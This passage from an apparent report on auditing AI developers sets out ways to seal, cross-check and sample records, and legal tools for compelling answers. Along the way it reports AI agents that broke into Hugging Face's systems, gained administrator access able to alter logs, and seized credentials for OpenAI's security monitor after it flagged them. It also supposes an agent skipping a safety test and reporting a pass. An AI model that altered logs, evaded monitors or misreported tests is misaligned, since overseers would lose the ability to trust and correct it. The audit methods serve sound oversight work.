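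Hugging Face published its own account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's full report. Forlini noted that Hugging Face's account included code and evidence from the company's systems, whereas OpenAI's was almost all text. METR relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in. It could also compare Hugging Face's account of how the attack ended with the transcripts, in which agents lost access on 13 July, the day Hugging Face says it cut them off.

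The agents may have been able to alter some of Hugging Face's logs, because they had gained administrator-level access to some of its systems. But an agent would have had to make matching changes at both companies to hide an event from a comparison of their records. Other companies could confirm smaller points. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws that the agents had exploited in its software service. Modal, a cloud company, confirmed that its platform was intact after agents took over a customer's system there, though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

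If an agent skips part of an internal safety test and reports a pass, no outside victim will have logs to compare with its report. The auditor can still look for records from systems the agent did not control, such as the bill for computing time. A test that stopped after 500 questions should have cost much less than one that asked all 10,000.

The auditor would first need to know which systems the agent could control, and when. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which had raised an alarm about them a few hours earlier.

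## How can records be protected against alteration and omission?

Anyone who controls a logging system, whether an AI agent with stolen credentials or an employee with an ordinary password, may be able to alter its records, including by deleting them. Engineers have inexpensive, well-tested ways to expose alteration. Omission is a separate problem, because if a record was never made, or the company never hands it over, the auditor has no earlier version to compare with and needs a second source to discover the gap.

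### Duties to keep records

In the United States, a company must preserve evidence once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, explains that judges can act only if a party should have kept the data, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. Data does not count as lost under the rule if another copy survives in a backup or at another company.

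If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear how the evidence disappeared. The harshest penalties require a finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party. Lawyers call the presumption an adverse inference, and use the same term when a party refuses without good reason to provide evidence it still has. Several federal appeals courts allowed an adverse inference for carelessness until the rules changed in December 2015. The change covers only electronic data, so some courts could still treat the loss of a paper checklist more harshly than the loss of a file.

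An audit under a private contract does not trigger this duty because it is not a lawsuit. A developer that routinely deletes chat messages after a month can usually keep doing so during the audit. Ordinary maintenance can also destroy evidence, as when OpenAI replaced a software service in July 2026 and erased its agents' earlier messages. An auditor can ask for a contract clause that lists the records to keep, suspends automatic deletion from signing, and requires the company to report any loss.

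Auditors can also use the courts' approach to intent. According to *Rule 37(e)*, ignoring a retention duty that a party knew about and usually honoured can suggest that it destroyed the data deliberately. If a developer kept the test logs for eleven releases but lost those for the twelfth, the auditor should want a better explanation than if the developer had never kept any.

AI companies have faced such duties mainly through lawsuits. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) describes a May 2025 preservation order in the copyright case that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI. The order made OpenAI keep conversations that it would normally have deleted within 30 days of a user's request. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach that broke the company's privacy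 commitments to users. The company stored the data separately, where only a small, audited legal and security team could reach it. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

OpenAI's privacy objection was serious because the order covered the private conversations of people not involved in the lawsuit. It applies much less to test results, approval emails and release checklists, which contain little about anyone outside the company.

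A company may not obey a preservation order. In July 2026, the publishers accused OpenAI of withholding evidence and acting in bad faith, according to Ray (2026) in *NY Times and Other Publishers Accuse OpenAI of Obstructing Evidence, Seek Sanctions*. OpenAI denied violating the order, Moreno (2026) reported the following month in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

OpenAI had itself made a similar accusation in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case*, it alleged that xAI had told staff to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically, even though xAI was planning to sue and so already had a duty to preserve evidence. OpenAI asked the court to appoint a neutral forensic inspector. These are claims by opponents in court, but they show how hard it is to prove a loss when only the accused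 party knew what the messages contained.

### Custody and write-once storage

Chain of custody is a documented history of who held a record and whether it could have been changed. Police officers keep one by sealing an object in a bag and signing for it each time it changes hands. An auditor would want to know which system created a test log, who could edit it there, who exported it, and how it was transferred. If the team under review exports the log, the chain is weak from the start. It is better for the company's IT staff to export it while the auditor watches, which takes perhaps an hour. KPMG had no such history for Wirecard's electronic copies.

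Stockbrokers have stricter duties. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), brokers that kept required records electronically used to need write-once storage, which prevents records from being rewritten or erased. Since 2023 they have been allowed to use an ordinary system instead, provided it keeps a complete time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where that applies, and lets someone recreate the original. The SEC expected this to let many firms keep the records in their existing business systems.

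The audit trail is in effect a chain of custody that software maintains. It is convenient, but an auditor has to ask who could switch it off or edit it. Write-once storage avoids that question, but it also preserves mistakes and personal data. Under either option, an outside firm or a senior executive must also promise regulators in writing to supply the records. An AI developer could make the same promise to its auditor, so that a named person would be answerable if a log could not be found.

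### Sealing records with hashes

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is one line or a year of logs. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single tick on a checklist produces a completely different hash. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody could feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

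An auditor who receives a file's hash in March can check in September that the company has produced the same file, without having read it in March. This suits companies that want to keep a record confidential until a dispute requires them to show it. If the record is easy to guess, such as "passed" or "failed", anyone with the hash could hash both words and see which matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

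A hash-chained log protects the order of entries as well as their contents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, each entry has a sequence number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash. The software calculates an entry's own hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and the entry's contents. The log below uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

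| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Cyberattack test started | 7c1e | b20f |
| 42 | Test stopped after 500 of 10,000 questions | b20f | 93da |
| 43 | Manager approved release | 93da | 5e68 |

If someone later changes entry 42 to say that the test finished, its hash will no longer be 93da and won't match the previous hash recorded in entry 43. Deleting entry 42 would leave a gap in the numbering, and the previous hash in entry 43 would match no entry. A checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break.

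However, a person with full control of the log could change entry 42 and then recalculate every later hash, leaving a chain with no breaks. To catch this, somebody outside the company needs a copy of the latest hash. If the developer emails it to the auditor every evening, any later change to the entries it covers will produce a hash that differs from the auditor's copy. Entries made since the last email remain unprotected. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator alone keeps the log, others still have to trust the operator.

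A log entry showing a manager's approval is strong evidence only if no employee could have added it afterwards. An email sent each evening would rule that out for every entry more than a day old.

A company can seal a log and still delete personal data from it. In *aiAuthZ*, the software can erase the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping the entries themselves, and it records the erasure in the log. The chain still passes verification because its hashes cover a fingerprint of the contents rather than the contents themselves. An auditor could see that a decision was made and what the outcome was, even after the underlying conversation had been erased.

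### Proving one record among a million

Checking one old entry in a hash chain can mean recalculating everything after it, and the auditor would need access to all those entries. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until only one hash is left, called the root, and gives the root to the auditor.

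With 1,048,576 (2^20) records, reaching the root takes 20 rounds. To prove that a record is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the record and the hash its branch was paired with in each round. The auditor hashes the record, joins the result to the first supplied hash, hashes the pair, and repeats the joining and hashing with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the root, the record was in the tree when the auditor received the root.

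The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the auditor learns nothing about the other million records. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. It also describes the largest use of the method, Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that protects billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

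A timestamp from outside the company can establish that a record existed by a certain time. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the company sends a record's hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the record. The imaginary developer's release checklist was dated one day before the release. A timestamp from that day would show that nobody filled in the form later.

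Even with timestamping, a company could timestamp two versions of a checklist, one approving the release and one refusing it, then show the auditor whichever was convenient. Requiring every version to have a numbered entry in the same sealed log would expose the other one. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing the records of AI agents, traces these old techniques to Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps and to Schneier and Kelsey's work on protecting logs from an intruder who later takes over the computer.

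### A sealed record can still be false

Sealing a record shows that it has not changed since, but not that it was true when made. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on aider, a harness, which is the software that runs a coding agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain to the harness's records and then made the harness write false ones. In 14 runs it left out one of the AI model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

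Records can also be wrong without any tampering. Dai and colleagues ran another harness, SWE-agent, as released. When the model sent several commands in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of 28 runs were missing commands for this or a similar reason, and a reader could not have noticed this from the records. A hash chain would not have revealed the missing commands, because it only detects changes to what was recorded.

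Some developers of sealed logs acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) states that its system protects the events it receives but does not try to guarantee that every event reaches it.

### Finding what is missing

Looking for gaps in the numbering can reveal missing records only if the software assigns a number as soon as someone opens a record. If a person chooses the number later, they can skip an awkward incident without leaving a gap. A gap does not always mean that someone removed a record, because many databases use up a number when a save fails. Records missing from the end leave no gap, so an auditor could open a test ticket on the first day and another on the last, then ask the company for every ticket numbered between them.

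When records aren't numbered, the auditor can compare separate systems. For the imaginary release, the auditor could look in at least four places to check whether the manager reviewed the test results.

| System | What a real review might leave there | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A meeting to discuss the results | People skip meetings, and talk without booking one |
| Code history | The version of the test that produced the results, and any later changes | Programmers can often set the date on a change themselves |
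| Access log | An entry when the manager opened the results | Opening a file is not reading it |
| Messages | Questions to the staff who ran the test | Staff may have used an app that deletes messages |

If one administrator can edit all four systems, the auditor has something closer to a single source.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates such a comparison with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The auditor has the agent's own log, a server's log of approvals, and a list of deliveries from the mail gateway, the system that every outgoing email passes through. Comparing the agent's log with the gateway's list shows whether the logged emails were sent and whether any sent emails are missing from the log. The agent's log is sealed and passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments and the gateway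 lists four.

The fourth email does not prove that the agent misbehaved, because a person might have sent it from the same account. Zhao would record it as undecidable and note that a missing record identifying the sender would settle the matter. Another email in the example has no approval on the server. If the server's log is complete, that email alone disproves the firm's claim, whereas proving the claim true requires evidence that covers every email. For a third email, the server's log is missing because the firm lost an hour of data while moving its storage, so an auditor could not conclude from the missing log that a breach occurred.

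Zhao also proves that no method can confirm a claim of this sort if the agent could have broken the rule without changing any record outside its control. Hashes and signatures do not help, since the agent's sealed log would look the same either way. The proof assumes that the outside records are accurate and that the agent's team cannot alter them, and an auditor would have to establish both in practice.

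Dai and colleagues built such an outside record by having their test environment log what passed between the harness and the AI model. They then compared this log with the harness's records. On one set of runs, with every rule fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also revealed the lost commands in SWE-agent's records.

The company that supplied the model had stored its own copy of every call, and these copies matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could use copies like these when an agent runs on another company's model. When a frontier developer runs agents on its own models, the supplier is the company under audit, so its copies are not independent.

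### Accounting for computing power

An auditor can look for training runs that a developer left out of its records by using compute accounting, which compares the total computing power available with the uses the developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the ideal result as declared uses that add up to 100% of the total.

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 AI chips for a 30-day month, or 14.4 million chip-hours. It declares 8 million for training, 4.2 million for serving customers and 1.5 million for experiments. That leaves 700,000 chip-hours, about 5%, unaccounted for. Idle chips and repairs might explain the gap, but so might an undeclared run on 2,000 chips for two weeks, which would use 672,000 chip-hours. The auditor can rule out an undeclared run that used more than 700,000 chip-hours, but not a smaller one.

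The developer could also hide a run by overstating how much compute its declared work used. If training reported as 8 million chip-hours needed only 5 million, the other 3 million could go to the hidden run. The auditor therefore has to estimate how much compute each job should have needed, but this varies even among honestly reported jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run described as 10<sup>25</sup> operations might have taken 1.5 times as many. It suggests re-running part of the declared work as a check, and it rates compute accounting as moderately feasible within a year.

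The total has to come from outside the developer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's use from allocation logs and billing records, and report it twice a year to the US government or accredited auditors. These reports are meant to help enforce export rules, but they would also give a safety auditor a total that the developer had not written. Developers that own their data centres would need another check, such as chip purchase records.

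Companies may find it fairly easy to account for their computing use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects frontier developers to track it closely already, because they need to plan costs and reserve hardware months ahead. It considers sorting the use into categories the main difficulty. Checking the totals would not reveal a training run that a team had labeled as an experiment.

### How many records to check

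An auditor who cannot read every record can draw some at random. If a fraction p of the records is faulty, each draw has a 1 − p chance of being sound. The chance that all n draws are sound is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one faulty record is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If 5% of records are faulty, an auditor who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record. If 1% are faulty, the auditor needs to check 299. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to show that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The required sample barely depends on the size of the collection, so 59 checks work about as well for a million records as for ten thousand.

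Sampling is much worse at finding a single fault. If one release test in 1,000 was skipped and the auditor checks 59, the chance of finding it is about 6%. A safety auditor may care more about that one test than about the general error rate. That auditor would do better to examine every record for the most dangerous tests and sample the rest.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises any faulty record they draw. Dai and colleagues asked AI models and people to spot records that the researchers had carefully altered in one place. The model that was best at telling altered records from unaltered ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. If an auditor notices only half of the faulty records drawn, 59 draws from a collection with 5% faulty records give a 78% chance of catching at least one, and a 95%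 chance takes 119 draws.

Sampling cannot reveal a fault in a record that never entered the collection. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 tests, 50 of them badly, and kept only the records of the other 950. The auditor could read all 950 and find nothing wrong. The formula would still give the impression of near-certainty, because it covers only the records on the list. Auditors therefore have to check for missing records before they sample.

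The result is equally uninformative if the company chooses the sample, since it can choose 59 good records. A similar dispute arose in the copyright case against OpenAI. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI offered. OpenAI then proposed to search those for the publishers' work and hand over only the matches. Two judges refused, the second in January 2026, and ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. One reason was that conversations with no copied text could also help to show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers. Auditors similarly want unremarkable records so that they can see what normal practice looks like and how often it fails.

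Sealing and sampling work well together. The developer first gives the auditor the root of a Merkle tree and the number of records in it, say one million. The auditor then draws 59 record numbers at random, and the developer produces those records with 20 hashes for each. The developer cannot alter the chosen records undetected, because it committed to their contents before the auditor picked them. The auditor gets a fair sample of the full set, and the developer reveals only 59 records.

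### Verifying how a developer trained a model

Researchers have applied the same approach to training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a training transcript, which contains the data, the settings and snapshots of the model saved along the way. An outsider picks pairs of consecutive snapshots and repeats the training between them to check whether the first leads to the second. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) develops methods a developer could use to prove which data produced a model.

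*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that writes a signed, hash-chained entry for each training step, including a compact fingerprint of the model, and replays randomly chosen steps. For the largest model tested, with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), training took at most 19% longer. The fast version works only if the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers. A developer could also train a second model with the software switched off, and the first model's record would show no sign of it.

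Cankaya and colleagues propose a device to catch hidden work. It would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that auditors could later ask the developer to account for any part of it. The device is still only a design, and they estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would also depend on physical monitoring to make sure that no traffic bypassed it.

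### What AI developers use so far

| Method | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Preserving data under a legal order | OpenAI did so in 2025; the publishers dispute how well it complied |
| Hash-chained logs and Merkle trees | In wide use for website certificates; prototypes for AI agents |
| A second record outside the agent's software | Dai and colleagues tested it on several hundred runs |
| Sealed training records with random replay | Liu and Sharma tested it on models of up to about 2 billion parameters |
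| Compute accounting by an outsider | Proposal, though developers probably have the internal figures |
| Hashing all data centre traffic | Design only |

Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine sixteen common frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record outsiders could check without trusting the software itself. Three kept a log that the software could only add to, and one of those included a checksum. A model from another company gave the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that met the standard.

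There is little public evidence that any frontier developer has sealed its safety records for an outside auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to pilot the methods that AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require. Regulation may also push developers towards better logs. Zhao notes that the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

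A developer could start sending its auditor one hash of its records each evening without waiting for any of this, and the hashes would reveal nothing confidential. This would protect records only from the day it began. An auditor hired by 31 December 2026 could use the hashes to check the sign-offs for releases in 2027, but would have to take the company's word that nobody had already edited those from 2026.

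## Can sworn statements or legal orders make up for a missing interview?

An auditor who has to rely on a company's claim, such as that nobody edited a log before the audit began, can at least ask for it in a sworn statement, which can carry penalties for lying. Governments can go further and order people to answer questions.

### Four ways to answer the same question

Suppose the auditor asks the imaginary developer whether its departed manager read the test results before signing the release checklist. Someone at the company could reply in an unsigned email. The company could give a signed attestation that the manager had read them. An employee who worked with the manager could sign a statement in their own name. Or the auditor could find the manager and ask for a sworn statement, in which knowingly lying is a crime.

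In the United States, a written statement can have the force of an oath without a notary. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1746, the person only has to sign and date it and declare under penalty of perjury that it is true. Anyone who signs a statement containing a material claim they don't believe can go to prison for up to five years.

| Form of answer | Who stands behind it | What may follow if it is false |
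|---|---|---|
| Unsigned answer | The company, though the auditor may not know who wrote it | Embarrassment, and perhaps a breach of the audit contract |
| Company attestation | The company | A breach of contract; if the company publishes it, possible action for deceiving consumers or investors |
| Named person's signed statement | That person, and often the employer | Discipline, a lawsuit for fraud, a damaged reputation |
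| Declaration under penalty of perjury | That person | Prison, where the perjury law applies |

The perjury law may not apply to an audit, because Section 1746 covers declarations that a federal law, rule or order requires or permits, as in a lawsuit or an agency's investigation. A contract between a developer and its auditor is not a federal law, rule or order, so a false declaration that stays in the auditor's files is probably not perjury. Signing a false declaration would be riskier if the company had agreed to give it to a federal agency, because knowingly lying to one about something material is a crime even without an oath.

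Financial auditors have more legal protection against false statements. US securities rules forbid a listed company's directors and officers from making materially false statements to its accountants, sworn or not. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can require information from any employee, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a materially misleading answer can face up to two years in prison. Neither law covers audits of AI safety.

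Even a valid declaration can mislead without being false, and its reader can't ask a follow-up question as an interviewer could. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying in his company's bankruptcy when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that the company had had one for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal account for nearly five years. In 1973 the US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true and the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

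A written declaration gives the auditor no chance to ask follow-up questions. A manager could truthfully swear to having "reviewed the results" after reading only a one-page summary. Without an interview, the auditor should therefore ask the manager to state which files they opened, on which day, and which result would have stopped the release. Specific answers leave less room for evasion, and the auditor can check the files and dates against the access logs.

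### Why auditors collect letters they do not rely on

Financial auditors must obtain a signed letter from management at the end of every audit. Under International Standard on Auditing 580, managers confirm in this letter that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, recorded every transaction, and given the auditor all relevant information and access. Under the same standard, these written representations are never sufficient evidence on their own and do not reduce the other work the auditor must do. The PCAOB's standard, AS 2805, also does not allow them to replace testing.

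ISA 580 still requires the letter because managers may think harder about a statement they have to sign than about a spoken one, and because a refusal or a change of wording may alert the auditor to a problem. AS 2805 adds that a letter reduces misunderstandings about what managers said.

A missing letter can therefore be more informative than a signed one, since managers who had forged bank confirmations would presumably sign a false letter too. Under ISA 580, an auditor who cannot get the core representations must decline to give an opinion, and under AS 2805 the auditor cannot give a clean one. KPMG reported that Wirecard's managers never signed the letter it had asked for.

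METR's 2025 assurance checklist for Anthropic worked much like a representation letter. An auditor of an AI developer could also ask the company to state that it has withheld nothing relevant, which is the most useful statement in such a letter, and could name in advance the managers who must sign it.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report personally. They must certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weakness in financial controls and any fraud involving managers or staff with a significant role in those controls. An executive who knowingly gives a false certificate under a separate criminal provision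 can be imprisoned for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the act was wilful.

An early test came at HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had inflated its profits for years. Its finance chief, Weston Smith, certified false accounts in August 2002, soon after the rule took effect. He went to the authorities the following March and pleaded guilty. The founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had also signed. Five former finance chiefs testified against him, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors had his signature, but they still had to prove he knew that what he had certified was false.

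These certificates cover a company's reports to investors. Anthropic filed documents for a public share sale in October 2026, so its executives will have to sign the certificates. But a false claim about a safety test would fall under the rule only if it appeared in those reports and mattered to investors.

### Does signing make people more honest?

A famous study on this question contained fabricated data. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In their field experiment, car insurance customers who signed at the top declared about 10% more miles, which would raise their premiums. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020 the same researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect in five related experiments with 4,559 people or in a close repeat of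 one original experiment with 1,235. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

The 2012 study compared two places to sign, so its failure is little evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2024. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a tax game in which players could earn more by under-reporting income. Some first agreed to one of 21 honesty oaths, and others took no oath. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. However, the stakes were small, and no participant's career depended on the answer.

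Research on auditors is closer to real life, but its results are more mixed. Around 2009, Britain began requiring the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report by name. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that companies' accounts then showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings, and that auditors qualified their opinions more often and charged higher fees. The change coincided with the financial crisis, which could also have made auditors more careful. Studies of a similar rule in the Netherlands (Allen Blay and colleagues, 2014) and of a US rule that makes audit firms disclose the partner's name (Lauren Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) found no clear improvement.

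A signature may make some people a little more careful, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as a reliable test of honesty. Its value to an auditor depends on how many people would refuse to sign something false. Suppose, using invented figures, that the auditor is 80% confident that a manager reviewed the results, and that 90% of managers who had reviewed them would sign a statement saying so. If 60% of managers who hadn't reviewed them would sign too, a signed statement raises the auditor's confidence to about 86%. If the threat of prison for lying cut that 60% to 20%, a signed declaration would raise the auditor's confidence to about 95%, and a refusal would lower it to 33%. But a manager who doubts that anyone could prove a lie may not find the threat very frightening.

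### Apollo's attestation rule

Under its agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI "provides formal attestation" or Apollo can establish the finding independently. This is an unusual use of attestations, because the company's written statement serves as a check on what employees said. METR did the reverse in 2025, when it used an interview to check Anthropic's written answers.

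If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo that one of the systems monitoring the company's agents had been off for two weeks, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it couldn't get the records, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. OpenAI told NPR that a similar process covers what assessors learn informally, Boise State Public Radio reported.

The rule protects OpenAI from having a secret that slipped out in conversation published, or one employee's mistake reported as fact. It also protects readers, because a single unconfirmed account is weak evidence. If the company attests to the same claim, it can be held accountable for it. Apollo is examining whether models try to undermine their developer's control. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the incidents that California's SB 53 requires companies to report include a model deceiving its developer to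 escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A false attestation on that subject could therefore break the same law's ban on false statements.

Attestations work least well for information that only people have. Records can confirm that a monitor was off, but they may not show that staff knew and were told to carry on, or that a team felt unable to object to a deadline. OpenAI has the most reason to decline to attest to such claims, and Apollo is least able to establish them by itself. Asking for an attestation also tells OpenAI what someone said, and OpenAI could often work out who said it, because it selects the authorised staff and the parties record formal conversations.

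If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. It can do the same for redactions. OpenAI may request these for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 think the overall arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. Apollo's right to report a refusal makes hiding things harder, though readers would learn only that Apollo had asked about something and OpenAI would not confirm it.

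They could not tell whether OpenAI refused because the engineer was wrong, because the fact was a trade secret, or because the company was embarrassed. Drawing an adverse inference from the refusal would be unfair in the first case and perhaps in the second. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by giving its reason each time it declined. The rule limits only what Apollo publishes, so a conversation can still lead its staff to a document they would not otherwise have requested.

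### Who can order an American company to answer

Unlike a private auditor, the FTC can compel cooperation when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

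Civil investigative demands, the FTC's version of a subpoena, give the agency two powers that auditors lack. It can require a company to answer written questions under oath, and it can require someone who knows how the company gathered its documents to swear that it has produced everything the demand covers. That certificate makes a particular person answerable for the claim, which addresses the hardest problem in a document-only audit, knowing whether the company has left anything out.

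After seeking documents, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that it had also demanded testimony from people at other, unnamed AI companies. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reported that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the demand to Anthropic's executives, but that the agency has not confirmed whether it sent similar demands to OpenAI's leaders. This sequence makes sense because investigators who have read the files can ask better questions and notice when an answer contradicts the files.

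The investigation is still a poor substitute for an auditor's interview. It concerns harm to consumers, so the FTC can more easily ask whether a company misled people about its safeguards than whether those safeguards are good enough. Federal law keeps most of what the FTC collects confidential unless the agency brings a case, so a private auditor would not normally see the transcripts. If a company refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

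Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to report on their business even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to describe their investments and partnerships within 45 days, according to the FTC. No similar order has yet led to a public study of how frontier developers make safety decisions.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on, which gives them more freedom than the FTC. A witness who defies a subpoena commits a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Issuing a subpoena is also a political choice. The Senate committee that studied the CIA's secret prisons had subpoena power but finished its study without interviewing anyone.

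Courts offer the most thorough questioning. In a civil lawsuit, each side can take depositions, which are pretrial interviews under oath, with a transcript and lawyers from both sides present. Federal rules normally allow ten depositions per side, each up to seven hours long. A party can also require a company to choose someone to testify for it, and that person must first find out what the company knows.

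One deposition has already supplied details that a private review of OpenAI left out. WilmerHale's interviews about the board's dismissal of Sam Altman produced only a short public summary. In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a former director who had voted for the dismissal, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Under questioning, he said that much of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. The memo alone might not have shown how much of the accusation was second-hand.

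Getting staff testimony this way requires a lawsuit. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas became public, alleging breaches of consumer protection law. California's later lawsuit, which cites the Hugging Face attack, might eventually let lawyers question the on-call staff who saw the first alarm on 27 June 2026. METR's terms excluded that subject. But cases take years, companies often settle before staff testify, and judges can seal the transcripts.

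### What the EU's AI Office can ask

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its main powers over them took effect on 2 August 2026. These powers escalate in steps, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The people legally authorised to represent the company must reply. A lawyer can reply for them, but the company remains fully responsible for errors. The Commission can therefore demand an answer about what the departed manager did, but the company decides who writes it.

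Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model directly if the developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model and its source code. Before demanding access, it can invite the developer to a "structured dialogue" about internal testing and safeguards. That may involve talking to knowledgeable staff, but Article 92 gives the office no right to choose or question them.

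The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules but does not add a power to summon witnesses. It requires documents to carry a secure electronic signature. It also allows extensive access to the technology, including the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the computers that run it, at every level that employees have. The Commission can make a developer switch off logs that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. The EU can therefore repeat the tests whose results the manager was supposed to have read, but it cannot summon the manager to explain what they did with those results.

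Different rules apply to some finished AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added Article 75a. It covers systems made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When inspecting such a system, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy and seal records, and ask staff for spoken explanations and record the answers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. The office can also order a company to keep data it might otherwise delete.

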